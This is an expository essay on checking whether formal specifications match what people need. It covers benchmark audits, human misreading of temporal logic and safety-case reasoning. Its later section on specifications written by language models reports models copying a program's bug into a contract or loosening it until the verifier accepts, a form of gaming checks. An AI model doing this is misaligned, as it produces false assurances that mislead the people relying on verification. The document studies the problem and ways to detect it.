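
Checking a specification requires examples of both correct and wrong outputs. Goldweber and colleagues tried 21 small proofs on ten faulty sorting contracts. Some faults went undetected by every proof that a wrong output fails, and others by every proof that a correct output passes. Two of the proofs were so simple that they detected none of the faults.

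Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running an existing program for the task, so a faulty program would supply faulty examples. An altered output also isn't always wrong. For example, swapping two students with the same grade may be harmless, and a specification that allows the swap shouldn't lose points.

### An audit of 161 specifications

People can also compare two specifications that different authors wrote from the same description. Sosso, Arora and Spitters did this on a large scale in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), using CLEVER, a benchmark for AI systems that write and verify programs in Lean. It has 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification. The AI system must write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the reference.

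Sosso and colleagues gave the problems to three AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent, it had to decide whether one was wrong or both were defensible, and support its decision with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers combined Claude's runs into one verdict per problem and checked its work for mistakes.

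The audit found 80 of the 161 references to be "arguably erroneous". The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding and is correcting the benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts did not contribute to the list, between them also found the reference at fault in 77 of 81 cases (the 80 and one with a faulty helper function). The team's acceptance is the strongest of this evidence, because AI models can share mistakes.

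The errors fall into 12 kinds. Five specifications have errors of two kinds, so the numbers add up to 85.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The specification describes decryption instead of encryption |
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | No program can meet a specification for converting numbers, because it demands that base 0 be a valid base |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | A formula for an area applies only if one of the inputs is 0 |
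| Missing requirement | 8 | A binary number may contain digits other than 0 and 1 |
| Conditions that also cover impossible cases | 7 | The best path must beat even paths of the wrong length, so no answer qualifies |
| Whole-number arithmetic | 4 | A negative strength becomes 0, because Lean's natural numbers stop at 0 |
| Reading past the end of a list or text | 4 | Lean supplies an A as the first letter of an empty text, and A counts as a vowel |
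| Missing special case | 4 | The number 0 stays in a list by mistake, because the specification treats it as having no digits |
| Mismatched number types | 3 | A list must have a negative length |
| "Or" that is trivially true | 3 | An "or" in place of an "and" cancels the requirement to return the longest item |
| "There exists" that is trivially true | 2 | An empty list passes |
| Unwanted requirement | 2 | The permitted error is too small for an answer rounded to two decimals |

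It is easy to write "and" where a specification needs "if ... then". Suppose a program should return n + 1 for positive n, and its result for other inputs doesn't matter. The specification "if n > 0, then the result is n + 1" expresses this. The specification "n > 0 and the result is n + 1" is inconsistent because it requires every input to be positive, which no program can guarantee. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain similar slips in translating an idea into Lean, and a consistency or vacuity check could find many of them. A specification that describes decryption by mistake is consistent, so only a comparison with the original need would expose the error.

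CLEVER's specifications are much shorter than seL4's, since each describes a single small function, yet half of them were wrong. People writing a benchmark may take less care than people specifying an operating system, so this error rate doesn't carry over to seL4, but it shows that short specifications can still be wrong.

The audit also allows a comparison between ways of finding errors. When the agents wrote programs and tried to prove them against the references, they reported only about half of the faulty ones. On most of the others, they proved a program correct against the wrong specification. This happened more often when the error had made the specification weaker: Claude proved a program correct against 13 of 17 such references, but only 21 of the other 64. Other researchers had tested the specifications automatically on many inputs and flagged 18 of the 161, far fewer than were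 found by comparing independently written specifications.

Equivalence proofs can also be vacuous. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. If no program can meet either specification, they count as equivalent however different they are. Claude proved two such equivalences on faulty problems. CLEVER could rule them out by also requiring a program that meets each specification.

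### Two defensible readings

For 13 further problems, Sosso and colleagues concluded that the agent's specification and the reference differed but were both reasonable. One problem asks for a number at which a polynomial equals zero. The agents took this literally and required an exact answer. But the benchmark requires the answer to be a fraction, and the solution of x³ + 2 = 0 is not a fraction, so no program could meet their specification. The reference accepts an approximate answer, although the English description never mentions approximation. Whoever needs the number has to decide how much error is acceptable.

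GPT-5.4 had also marked as wrong eight references that the audit found sound. Five of these were among the 13 with two reasonable readings, so the disagreement was partly about what counts as an error.

Even an undisputed finding can depend on such a judgement. One of CLEVER's problems asks for a program that swaps the case of every letter in a text. The reference specification requires each letter to change case but doesn't require it to stay the same letter, so Q is an acceptable answer for b, as it was for `changeCase`. The audit lists this as an error, and the CLEVER team agreed, but the audit also calls it an uncommon but defensible reading of the description. A tool can quickly show that the specification accepts Q for b. Goldweber and colleagues write that in testing specifications "human intuition is always the final oracle", and here a person has to say that the answer should have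 been B.

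## Checking a specification against needs and the world

To say that the answer should have been B, a person has to know what the program is for and notice that the specification accepts Q. In many projects no single person can do both. A train driver knows that trains stop in tunnels but may not be able to read a formula about a speed signal, and an engineer who can read the formula may never have worked on a railway.

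### Reading the rules

The most direct check is to have people who know the domain read the specification and point out whatever looks wrong. Somebody has to choose the reviewers and decide whether to show them the formulas or an English translation. Formulas are easy to misread, and a translation can introduce errors of its own.

Engineers often write rules about behaviour over time in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread one form, linear temporal logic. Many of their questions used a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The formula "Red until Green" means that Green must come on at some point and Red must stay on until then. Many readers thought the formula allowed Green never to come on. Others thought it required Red to go off when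 Green comes on, which it doesn't.

Another common mistake is leaving out the word "always". A formula without it usually applies only to the first moment. For example, the rule "if the train is moving, the doors are shut" would then be true of any journey that begins at a standstill, even if the doors open a minute later with the train at full speed. Readers tended to supply the missing "always" themselves, so a reviewer could easily take this rule to mean what its author intended.

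| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

All the researchers had seen the logic before, and most worked in formal methods. The formulas were short, but participants were supposed to answer without a tool that could check what a formula meant, so an engineer with such a tool might do better.

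A reviewer who understands the rules correctly also has to judge whether they are enough. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The rules, written in a form of temporal logic for signals that change over time, governed a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players. Given a starting position and a set of rules, participants decided whether every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases and earned 67 cents per correct answer.

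On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who approved every one would have scored about 50%.

The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, though the correlation was weak (0.28). They were just as confident when wrong as when right.

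Participants were right more than half the time about valid specifications, but less than half the time about those that allowed Blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For example, if the rules require Blue to reach the flag by step 20 and keep away from red players, but omit the return home, a reviewer can easily imagine a winning plan that obeys them. To reject the rules, the reviewer has to think of a plan in which Blue reaches the flag and stays there.

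The game was new to everyone, and mistakes had minor consequences. Siu and colleagues decline to predict from it how well people would validate real robots. But they also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 whose authors claimed that temporal logic specifications are easy for people to interpret. None of the authors had tested the claim on anyone but themselves.

Programmers reading more familiar notation have a similar weakness. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition that a language model had written. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Experience made no detectable difference.

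The hardest case was a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1]. The incorrect postcondition required [1, 1] because it kept repeats from the first list. Of the programmers who saw it, 10% recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct postcondition for the same function approved it.

English explanations didn't help overall. People were less accurate with explanations that left out part of the postcondition than with exact ones, yet more confident than with no explanation. Projects that show their domain experts only a summary risk the same effect.

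In this experiment, a postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected some correct result. An attempt to prove a correct program against it would expose that kind of error anyway. The evidence on weak postconditions comes from the programmers' ratings of how completely each correct postcondition described its function. These ratings correlated only slightly (0.18) with the number of planted bugs the postcondition could catch.

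Reviews still find errors. Fonseca's team found a useless check in a verified system partly by reading. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) describes an automated method for finding where a written specification disagrees with existing code. Professional analysts separately audited one system's requirements, and the odds that the method had also implicated a requirement were four times as high if the analysts had flagged it. An expert checked 30 automatic corrections to another specification against the source code and found that five introduced false claims. These results don't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

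Readers may also do better when someone has already established that the formal statements are true. *Viverra* (2026) tested people recruited online with ten multiple-choice questions about programs, and those who saw verified annotations were more accurate on eight of them. But each question was based on one of the annotations, and participants did not have to judge whether the annotations described the right behaviour.

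### Watching the specification run

People can also check a specification without using formal logic, by judging the behaviour it allows. Somebody writes a quick prototype that obeys the specification, or a tool generates examples of allowed behaviour, and people who know the domain watch and object to anything that looks wrong.

People checking a specification can choose the examples themselves. In *STL*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge whether each of ten sets of rules would always lead to a win. One group simply answered. The other two first had to draw paths for the blue player. To answer "valid", they had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules, and to answer "invalid", one losing path that obeyed them. For one of these two groups, software checked each path against the rules.

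Average accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because this time there were only two possible answers and guessing would give 50%. One losing path is enough to prove that the rules are inadequate, but three winning paths are only weak evidence that they are adequate. A person who expects the rules to work has no reason to spend time on a losing path.

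A tool can choose the examples instead. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which the user never reads a formula. The tool starts with a large set of candidate formulas, perhaps millions, and shows the user one example of behaviour at a time. The user labels it acceptable or unacceptable, and the tool discards every candidate that is inconsistent with the label. The user does not have to think of the awkward cases, but the method can only succeed if the right formula is among the candidates.

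Whoever builds a simulation also has to choose how much of the world to show. If a simulation of the train doors displays only the train's speed and whether the doors are open, a driver will see a stationary train with open doors and approve. The driver can object only if the simulation also shows the tunnel, so it has to include things that the specification doesn't mention. Airbus's flight simulation for the A330 did this by showing what the whole aircraft did, but nobody tried the input that would have revealed the error.

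### A second team

A project can have a second team write a specification without seeing the first, then compare the two. In the CLEVER audit, this kind of comparison exposed far more errors than automatic testing had.

The comparison is also useful when neither team has made a mistake. Greenman and colleagues asked people to formalise sentences such as "Blue will turn on", by which they meant that Blue is on now or at some later time. Some participants reasonably took this to mean that Blue is off now and comes on later. When two teams disagree in this way, they have found an ambiguous sentence, and somebody can ask its author what it was meant to say.

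The greater risk is that both teams make the same mistake, as some of Knight and Leveson's students did. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, at least one answer for every sentence left out a needed "always", and this was the most common error in all three groups. If two writers both forget it, their formulas will match, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

The second team can start from the same English document as the first, or it can start by talking to the people who will use the system. Talking to them costs more, but it can reveal errors in the document.

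If the teams write in English, comparing their statements is less reliable than proving two formal specifications equivalent. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment*, an automatic comparator judged 50 pairs of probes to have the same meaning, and a person who hadn't seen its verdicts agreed on 48. The other two pairs differed in scope.

### Starting from the accident

Reviewers, users and second teams mostly respond to what they are shown. Hazard analysis starts from the losses people want to avoid and works backwards to the conditions that could cause them, so it can identify properties that nobody thought to specify.

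For the train doors, one such loss is a passenger falling onto the track. This can happen whenever a door is open with no platform beside it, even if the train is stopped, so the doors should open only at a platform. The rule that the doors must open at speed 0 also doesn't specify which side. Many trains have doors on both sides, and at an ordinary station the rule would open half of them onto the neighbouring track.

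Analysts have to choose which losses to list and how far to trace their causes. Airbus's safety assessment listed the dangerous nose-down command but only one way it could happen.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an incident that shows why the level of a property matters too. On 8 February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding them were empty and those feeding the other two engines were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. The crew landed at Amsterdam.

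Two computers managed the fuel, and the one rated healthier sent commands to the pumps. On this flight, that computer calculated the right commands but couldn't send anything, so the pumps never received them. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby guess that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

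They trace the emergency to a mistake in the requirements for judging a computer's health. Checking each computer against its own requirements would probably not have exposed this mistake. But a property of the whole aircraft, such as a minimum amount of fuel in the tank feeding each engine, would have been violated well before the engines stopped, whatever the cause.

### Watching the assumptions

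A system can also check such a property while it runs. Littlewood and Rushby recommend a simple monitor, separate from the main software, that raises an alarm when the system violates a claim from its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. Tools can generate a monitor automatically from a formal property, but a monitor generated from the component's own specification would inherit any errors in that specification.

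A system can monitor its domain assumptions in the same way. The zoo's turnstile relied on a damper to keep any two pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. The computer already receives a signal for every push, so it could record the time between them. Ben's push, 320 milliseconds after Ann's, would have shown that the assumption was false. Ben would still have got in, but the computer could then have called a technician and started locking the barrier immediately after each paid push.

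The designer has to decide which assumptions to monitor, and some need new equipment. The train-door controller has no input showing whether the train is at a platform, so monitoring that assumption requires another sensor. Long periods without an alarm can also mislead. If visitors arrive far apart, no two pushes come close together even if the damper is broken, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the damper works.

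Every alarm also needs a response, so a false alarm can shut down a reactor or stop a train unnecessarily, and operators may start to ignore later alarms. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the risk of false alarms to the risk of missed ones when they assess a design.

### What a 2% doubt does to a claim

None of these checks can make anyone certain that a specification is right. Littlewood and Rushby give a way to include the remaining doubt in a claim about the whole system:

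chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × D

C is the chance of a fault at the top level, such as in the safety requirements. D is the chance of failure if the top level has no fault. The formula cautiously assumes that a system with a top-level fault is certain to fail.

Suppose a vendor has proved a program correct, and the remaining risk from the compiler, the hardware and the proof checker is one failure in a billion uses. The people who assessed the specification think there is a 2% chance that it is wrong in a way that matters. The formula gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000000001, or 2.0000001%. Changing the two inputs has very different effects:

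| Chance that the specification is wrong | Failure chance the proof leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in a billion | 2.0000001% |
| 2% | None | 2% |
| 1% | 1 in a billion | 1.0000001% |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1.0001% |

A perfect proof would barely reduce the total, but halving the doubt about the specification would halve the total, even if the rest of the system became a thousand times less reliable.

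The 2% is an upper limit for a single use, because a wrong specification may cause failures only rarely. If it caused a failure once in 10,000 uses, the chance per use would be 2% of 1 in 10,000, or two in a million, which is still 2,000 times the figure from the proof. The two would be equal only if a wrong specification caused a failure once in 20 million uses. Over a million uses, however, a specification with the 1-in-10,000 fault is practically certain to cause a failure, and the total chance of at least one failure is about 2.1%.

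Littlewood and Rushby developed the formula for systems with two channels, such as the two that can shut down the reactor at the UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody expected it to be free of faults. The secondary channel is simple and hard-wired. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" because it may have no design fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They distinguish perfection from correctness because a program can be correct with respect to a flawed specification.

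Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. The system fails only if channel A fails when the reactor needs it and channel B is not perfect. They assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
2. B is either perfect or not, and this doesn't depend on the particular occasion. So the two chances can be multiplied, which is not safe for two ordinary programs, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.
3. Both channels may share a misunderstanding of the requirements. That chance goes into C.

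If A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing the first two chances to 1 in 10,000 each makes their product a thousand times smaller but only halves the total, because C remains. British assessors often refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these "claim limits" as assessors' acknowledgement that some doubt at the top always remains.

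### Lowering the doubt

The experiments on reading let us estimate how much one approval lowers the chance that a specification is wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 specifications are wrong. If reviewers are as accurate as the programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, they approve about 102 of the wrong ones and 7,242 of the right ones. The share that is wrong is then 1.4% among approved specifications, compared with 2% before review. If reviewers only matched the programmers' accuracy on the function that finds shared elements, it would be 1.95%. An expert with days to spend should do better than a volunteer who spends two minutes, but none of these studies measured how much better.

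A concrete counterexample, such as the train in the tunnel, is much better evidence of a specification error than a reviewer's disapproval, because other people can check it. The absence of a counterexample is stronger evidence for the specification if somebody tried hard to find one.

Use without failure is also evidence that a specification is right. If a wrong specification would cause a failure once in 10,000 uses, then 10,000 uses without one reduce the probability that the specification is wrong from 2% to about 0.75%, and 50,000 reduce it to about 0.014%. But if the fault appears only once in 28 million uses, as rarely as the spikes that pitched the A330 down, 10,000 uses without failure leave the probability at practically 2%. These calculations assume that future use will resemble past use, which was not true of binary search once lists grew to a billion items.

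*Conservative bounds for the pfd* describes how assessors can start from a cautious estimate of a two-channel system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and revise it after a run without failures. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* extends the idea to experience with earlier, similar systems. That experience can help with a new product that has no record of its own, but the specification is often what differs between the old product and the new one.

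The 2% starting figure is the weakest part of this calculation because it is an assumption, and assessors have little to base such a number on. Littlewood and Rushby admit that there was no experience in assessing the chance that a channel is imperfect, and that they "really have little idea" what values people would choose. CLEVER's error rate can't be used to estimate the chance of an error in a carefully reviewed railway standard. The formula is therefore best used to compare where effort would help, and any total smaller than the doubt about the specification is suspect.

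An assessor's estimates for the two channels may also depend on one another. If channel A fails a test, the assessor may start to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and should then doubt channel B more as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this dependence between beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a method that avoids the problem, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor might be 95% confident that channel A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the chance of channel B being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the claims gives a failure chance below 1 in 100 million, and adding the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves 85% confidence in that result. A separate 2% doubt about the specification that both channels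 follow would lower the confidence to 83%.

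## Specifications written by language models

How much to doubt a specification depends on who wrote it and how carefully. More and more specifications have no human author, because language models can now write the program, the specification and the proof. This has made proofs much easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for a single verification project at Anthropic, about 5,000 times the length of the seL4 proof. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the world's software by ten and its "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand.

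### One author for everything

The effort a proof takes doesn't affect its validity. But the seL4 proof exposed errors in the specification partly because one team wrote the abstract specification and another wrote the code. If one model reads a program and then writes a contract for it, much of that independence is lost.

Suppose a bus company wants passengers aged 65 and over to travel free and everyone else to pay £2. A programmer writes `if age > 65`, so a passenger aged exactly 65 pays. Somebody gives a model the company's rule and the program, and asks for a contract. If the model writes a faithful one, the proof fails at age 65. The tool sends the verifier's error message back to the model, which tries again. Any of these changes will make the error disappear:

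| Change | Result | Verifier's report | Fare at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the program | Free if age is at least 65 | Verified | Free |
| Copy the bug into the contract | Contract: free if age is over 65, otherwise £2 | Verified | £2 |
| Loosen the contract | Contract: the fare is free or £2 | Verified | £2 |

A tool that stops as soon as the verifier accepts treats all three changes as equally good. If the model can edit only the contract, it can make only the two bad changes.

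Amster and colleagues mention two tools, SpecGen and AutoSpec, that keep whichever contract the verifier accepts. Another system, AlphaVerus, tests whether each specification is too weak by trying to write a trivial program that meets it. Without this check, a model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken the specification.

### Contracts for 903 wrong programs

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write such contracts. It used 903 incorrect C programs submitted to programming contests, each with the text of the problem it was meant to solve. The programs averaged 33 lines and gave wrong answers rather than crashing. Three models, with their reasoning modes switched off, wrote a specification for each program without being told that the programs were wrong. The verifier Frama-C then tried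 to prove each program against its specification.

The programs in this experiment give wrong answers, so a good specification makes the proof fail. A proof can also fail for other reasons, so the researchers ran each specification on up to 40 contest tests and recorded whether it accepted the program's wrong answers.

| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification had syntax errors | 413 | 176 | 390 |
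| Proof failed, specification consistent with the requirement | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Proof failed, specification wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Proof passed, specification copied the bug | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Proof passed, specification too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |

Each model wrote a specification consistent with the requirement for about a quarter of the programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or 7%, the verifier approved a wrong program. The specification had copied the program's error in 111 of these cases and was too weak in the other 74. The difference is large for GPT-5.5 and almost zero for DeepSeek.

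Copied errors are more worrying than loose contracts. A mutation check would expose the loose contract for the bus fare, but the contract that copies the bug would do very well on the same check, because almost any further change to the program would violate it. To find the error, someone has to compare the contract with the company's rule.

The quarter is a rough figure. A specification counted as consistent if it rejected more than 40% of the program's wrong answers, and it did not have to accept the right ones, so some of those 676 specifications are probably faulty. The automatic method also missed some consistent specifications, because GPT-5.5 tended to write complicated ones that the tests couldn't classify. In a sample of 50 of its specifications, people judged 15 consistent, while the automatic method found only 7. Wang and colleagues also warn that contest problems are more detailed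 and less ambiguous than industrial requirements, and that the programs are small.

A second experiment used 500 correct programs. Showing the models the requirement as well as the program lowered the share of their specifications that verified from 22.7% to 18.5%.

The problem asks for the number of cells in a growing diamond. It starts as one cell, and each step adds every cell that touches a side of the diamond, so the first three counts are 1, 5 and 13. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was shown only the program, it wrote a postcondition requiring the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C proved this immediately, since the postcondition repeats the program's formula. When GPT-5.5 was also shown the problem, it defined the count as the problem does, with the nth diamond having 4(n − 1) more cells than the one before. That specification could have exposed a wrong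 formula, but connecting it to the program takes a proof by induction, and the automatic solvers didn't find one. Comparing tools by pass rate would therefore favor the specification that repeats the program.

In a more elaborate procedure, the model first worked out the contract from the requirement alone, then revised the specification over several rounds using the verifier's messages. A model acting as judge could end the process even if the proof still failed. This procedure helped a little, raising the share of wrong programs with a consistent specification from 25.0% to 29.5%, but the numbers of wrong, weak and copied specifications did not fall consistently. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that further repair may push a specification towards the faulty program.

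The specification method was also tested on telling correct programs from incorrect ones. On 557 programs, its best version scored 0.27, where guessing gives 0.5. HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about the program in English, scored 0.79 on average. The specification method's score is low partly because a failed proof on a wrong program seems to have earned credit only if the specification was also judged consistent. Counting only whether the proof passed, the figures for the full benchmark give about 0.56, which is still close to guessing, mainly because the verifier also failed to approve most of the correct programs.

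### Verified against what?

A verifier can also accept a program that has no postcondition. Dafny still checks that such a program finishes and never reads past the end of an array, but it doesn't check that the answer is correct.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" percentage merges three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
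- Is the proof bound to the specification? They test this by checking whether at least one postcondition names a function or predicate from a separate specification file.
- Does the specification capture what people wanted?

An experiment with a re-created 2025 system by Li and colleagues shows that Dafny can accept a program without any postcondition bound to the specification. In this system, a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.7 and ran the system ten times on each of the 164 small tasks in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Of the accepted programs, 5.3% had any postcondition, and 1.9%, about 31 programs, had one bound to the specification. On two larger benchmarks, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs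 had a postcondition bound to the specification.

Opus wrote programs without postconditions, probably because the example in the prompt has none. Like the example, the programs instead list expected outputs, which Dafny assumes to be correct during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people summarise such systems rather than the system itself. Most of the programs were good, since 92.6% of the 1,640 passed HumanEval's ordinary tests. But those tests are the evidence that the answers were right, and the 99.1% verification rate adds very little to it.

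The 5.3% figure is more informative than the 1.9% figure because the binding test is crude. A contract requiring the result to equal `2 * x` is a good one for a doubling program, but it fails the test because it names nothing from a specification file. A contract that uses a named predicate passes even if the predicate is always true. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge these flaws, and add that they tried only one family of models and can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

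Their own system, VCG, rejects any component that fails the binding test. Separate AI agents write its specifications, programs and proofs, although Opus 4.7 powers all of them. All 18,008 components it delivered were bound to a specification, but some of the programs were still wrong:

| Benchmark, in Rust | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 | 11.5% |
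| VeriContest (LeetCode problems) | 1,545 | 229 | 14.8% |

A weak predicate with a reassuring name can let an incorrect program pass verification. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition uses a predicate called `MaxCorrect`. The predicate accepts any non-negative result, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 verifies.

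The test failures don't prove that the specifications were wrong. The error could be in the translation into Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves, and Vempaty and colleagues call the figures a proxy. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a specification is right either. Vempaty and colleagues ran stricter checks on the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed, including running each postcondition on right and wrong answers. Only 535 of the programs, or 41%, had contracts that passed every check.

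### Running the specification on real attacks

Checking a specification against right and wrong answers is a good test only if those answers include difficult cases. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes its cases from Codeforces, a programming contest website where participants attack each other's solutions with inputs designed to break them. These attacks supply difficult cases that are independent of the model being tested. In each of the 581 tasks, a model writes a precondition and a postcondition for a problem in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The paper also extends Verus to run specifications on concrete cases.

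On average, each task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong ones. A specification passes only if it classifies every case correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. Those of three open models passed on between 21.5% and 25.5%.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% without the invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of its failures were therefore specifications that accept everything they should but also some things they shouldn't, and a verifier doesn't reveal this kind of error.

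Writing a correct program seems to be easier for these models than specifying one. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have one right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model had solved 153 of them in Python. A model's ability to write correct code for a problem therefore doesn't show that it can specify the problem correctly.

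Scores for specifications written by language models depend heavily on how the test works. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write Rocq specifications for the HumanEval tasks. The best score was 28.05% and the worst 1.22%. But a specification could score only if a model also proved that it accepts every known right answer. When the researchers tried the same procedure on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model found all the necessary proofs for only 30.5% of them. Most of the apparent specification errors may therefore be failures to find a proof.

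Running a specification also leaves some errors undetected. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files that four systems and five models had generated for 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 that were usable for the analysis. The study then checked these for trivial contracts, ran test cases, and tried to prove each contract equivalent to a reference that came with the task. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

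The test cases rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Of those that passed every available case, 63.2% were proved equivalent to the reference. The rest may still be correct, because the prover may have failed to find a proof. For 55% of all flagged files, the failed proof was the only evidence against them.

To find out what the cases miss, the researchers altered good contracts. The cases caught 334 of 415 loosened postconditions and 46 of 62 loosened preconditions. In one task, the researchers deleted the rule that a number N must be positive. Every invalid input in the test set also broke one of the remaining rules, so the altered contract still rejected all of them. Invalid inputs are therefore most useful when each breaks only one rule.

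The same study gives a reason not to rank systems by how often the verifier accepts their work. The acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's specifications were not clearly better.

In some cases the models' contracts were better than the reference. One reference, for a program that finds the smallest number in an array, left out the condition that the result must be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five models, included it. After the researchers added the condition to the reference, 10 of the 11 contracts were provably equivalent to it. The researchers also reviewed 61 suspicious references and classed 36 as probably defective, consistent with the audit of CLEVER. When models' contracts repeatedly differ from a human specification in the same way, the specification may be wrong and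 is worth checking.

### Translating a specification back into English

Most projects don't have thousands of contestants producing awkward inputs. A simpler check is to show a model the requirement and the specification and ask whether they match. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications this way. It approved 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong, about a quarter. A different judge might have done better, since a model that misinterprets a requirement when writing the specification could misinterpret it again when judging.

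Claimcheck, the tool that Amster and colleagues present in their paper of the same name, addresses another weakness of this kind of judging. A model that has just read "sort a list" is inclined to see sorting in whatever follows. So claimcheck splits the work:

1. One model translates the formal specification into English without seeing the requirement.
2. A second model compares that translation with the requirement and decides whether they promise the same thing.

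The contract was supposed to remove the first element of an array, but its English translation describes a result that contains all elements except the last. The error is hard to see in `a[0..a.Length - 1]` and easier to see when the translation is compared with the English requirement.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Faulty pairs are usually made by introducing an error into a correct one, so a judge can score well just by noticing edits. To prevent this, they made about a third of the pairs by rewriting a correct statement without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a double negation.

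The score averages the percentage of faithful statements the judge accepts and the percentage of faulty statements it rejects, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
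| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck's judge also receives the list, so the fairer comparison is with a single model given the same information. The gain over that model is 4.2 to 6.0 points, compared with 8.2 to 9.8 points over the simplest method.

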